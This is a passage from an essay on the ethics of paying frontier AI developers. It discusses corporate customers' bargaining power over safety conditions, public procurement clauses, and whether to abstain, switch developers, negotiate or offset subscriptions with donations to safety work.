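A firm that builds its products on one developer's models contributes in more ways than an individual subscriber does. Suppose a start-up pays OpenAI $3 million a year to run a legal assistant, as much as 12,500 subscribers pay. The lawyers who use the assistant may not know whose model it is. The start-up's staff also report faults, adapt their product to each new model and plan around the next one. They mainly intend to sell legal software, but if they helped to design or test the next model, they would be much closer to taking part in OpenAI's project.

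### Companies as customers

Companies can do more than individuals because they negotiate with the supplier. Anthropic's chief executive would probably take a call from any of its five largest customers. QuitGPT's organisers say that 500 people have signed a petition asking the University of Edinburgh to cancel a contract worth over $1 million a year. A single university committee could decide whether to cancel that contract, which is worth as much as more than 4,000 individual subscriptions.

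Cancelling chatbot accounts may not reduce what a company spends on AI, though. The Information, citing figures from the payments firm Ramp, reported that more companies were dropping chatbot subscriptions while spending on direct access to models kept rising. To know what it contributes, a company has to count all its AI spending, including software that runs on a developer's models.

If a customer pays OpenAI $100 million a year and OpenAI keeps half of that after the cost of serving the customer, it would rather grant a request costing up to $50 million a year than lose the contract. The customer could therefore get a $5 million independent safety test, but probably not a one-month delay to a model. OpenAI takes in about $4.2 billion a month, so a delay that cost it even 5% of one month's revenue would cost over $200 million. Twenty such customers asking together might get the delay, though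 competition law can restrict joint boycotts by rival firms.

The threat to leave also has to be credible. A company that has built its software around one model must rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and retrain its staff before it can switch. If that would cost $30 million, the developer knows the customer will tolerate a lot before leaving. The customer can protect itself by keeping some of its work on a second developer's models from the start. It can also negotiate the right to stay on an older model while it examines the safety results for a new one.

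Some public buyers already set conditions. Public bodies in the European Union can use model contract clauses for buying AI, which cover areas such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The clauses protect people affected by the purchased system. A buyer worried about catastrophe would also need to ask about the developer's conduct, such as whether it completed the tests in its published safety policy.

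The most prominent attempt by a large customer to change a developer's safeguards in 2026 was meant to weaken them. Farrant reports that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to loosen its restrictions or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused, but OpenAI was ready to take its place. A buyer that wants stricter safeguards can also use the competition between developers by sending its conditions to several of them before signing with any.

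### Abstaining, switching, bargaining and offsetting

Abstaining is the only one of these remedies that ends a customer's contribution. It makes most sense for someone who thinks all frontier developers are acting wrongly and gets little from their products. It is harder to justify for a doctor who finds that a model catches her mistakes, because her patients would also be worse off without it. She might use a small open model on her own computer, which sends no money to a frontier developer. Switching developers is worthwhile if there is good evidence that one is safer. A customer who switches for that reason should tell both companies, because neither can infer the reason from a cancelled payment. Large companies can usually do more by setting conditions, if they are prepared to leave when the developer breaks them.

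A customer could also keep her subscription and offset it by donating to independent safety work. A donation that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe helps the same people the subscription endangers, so if it reduces the risk by at least as much as the subscription adds, nobody is worse off. Offsetting is a poor excuse for most other wrongs. A man who pays towards a murder can't make up for it by saving a stranger's life, because the victim gains nothing.

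It is hard to know how much to give as an offset. Suppose independent safety groups have $500 million a year between them, a hundredth of OpenAI's revenue. A gift of $2.40 would then be the same share of their funding as $240 is of OpenAI's revenue. But these shares don't measure danger, and some safety research helps developers release models sooner, so a cautious subscriber might give as much as she pays, or more. The gift is an offset only if she wouldn't have made it anyway, and she could also cancel her subscription and still donate.

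On Lepora and Goodin's view, the subscription still contributes to a wrong, even if subscribing and donating together is a good thing to do. Offsetting also doesn't secure anyone's consent, so if developers wrong people by exposing them to danger without asking, a donation that halves the danger still leaves those people wronged.
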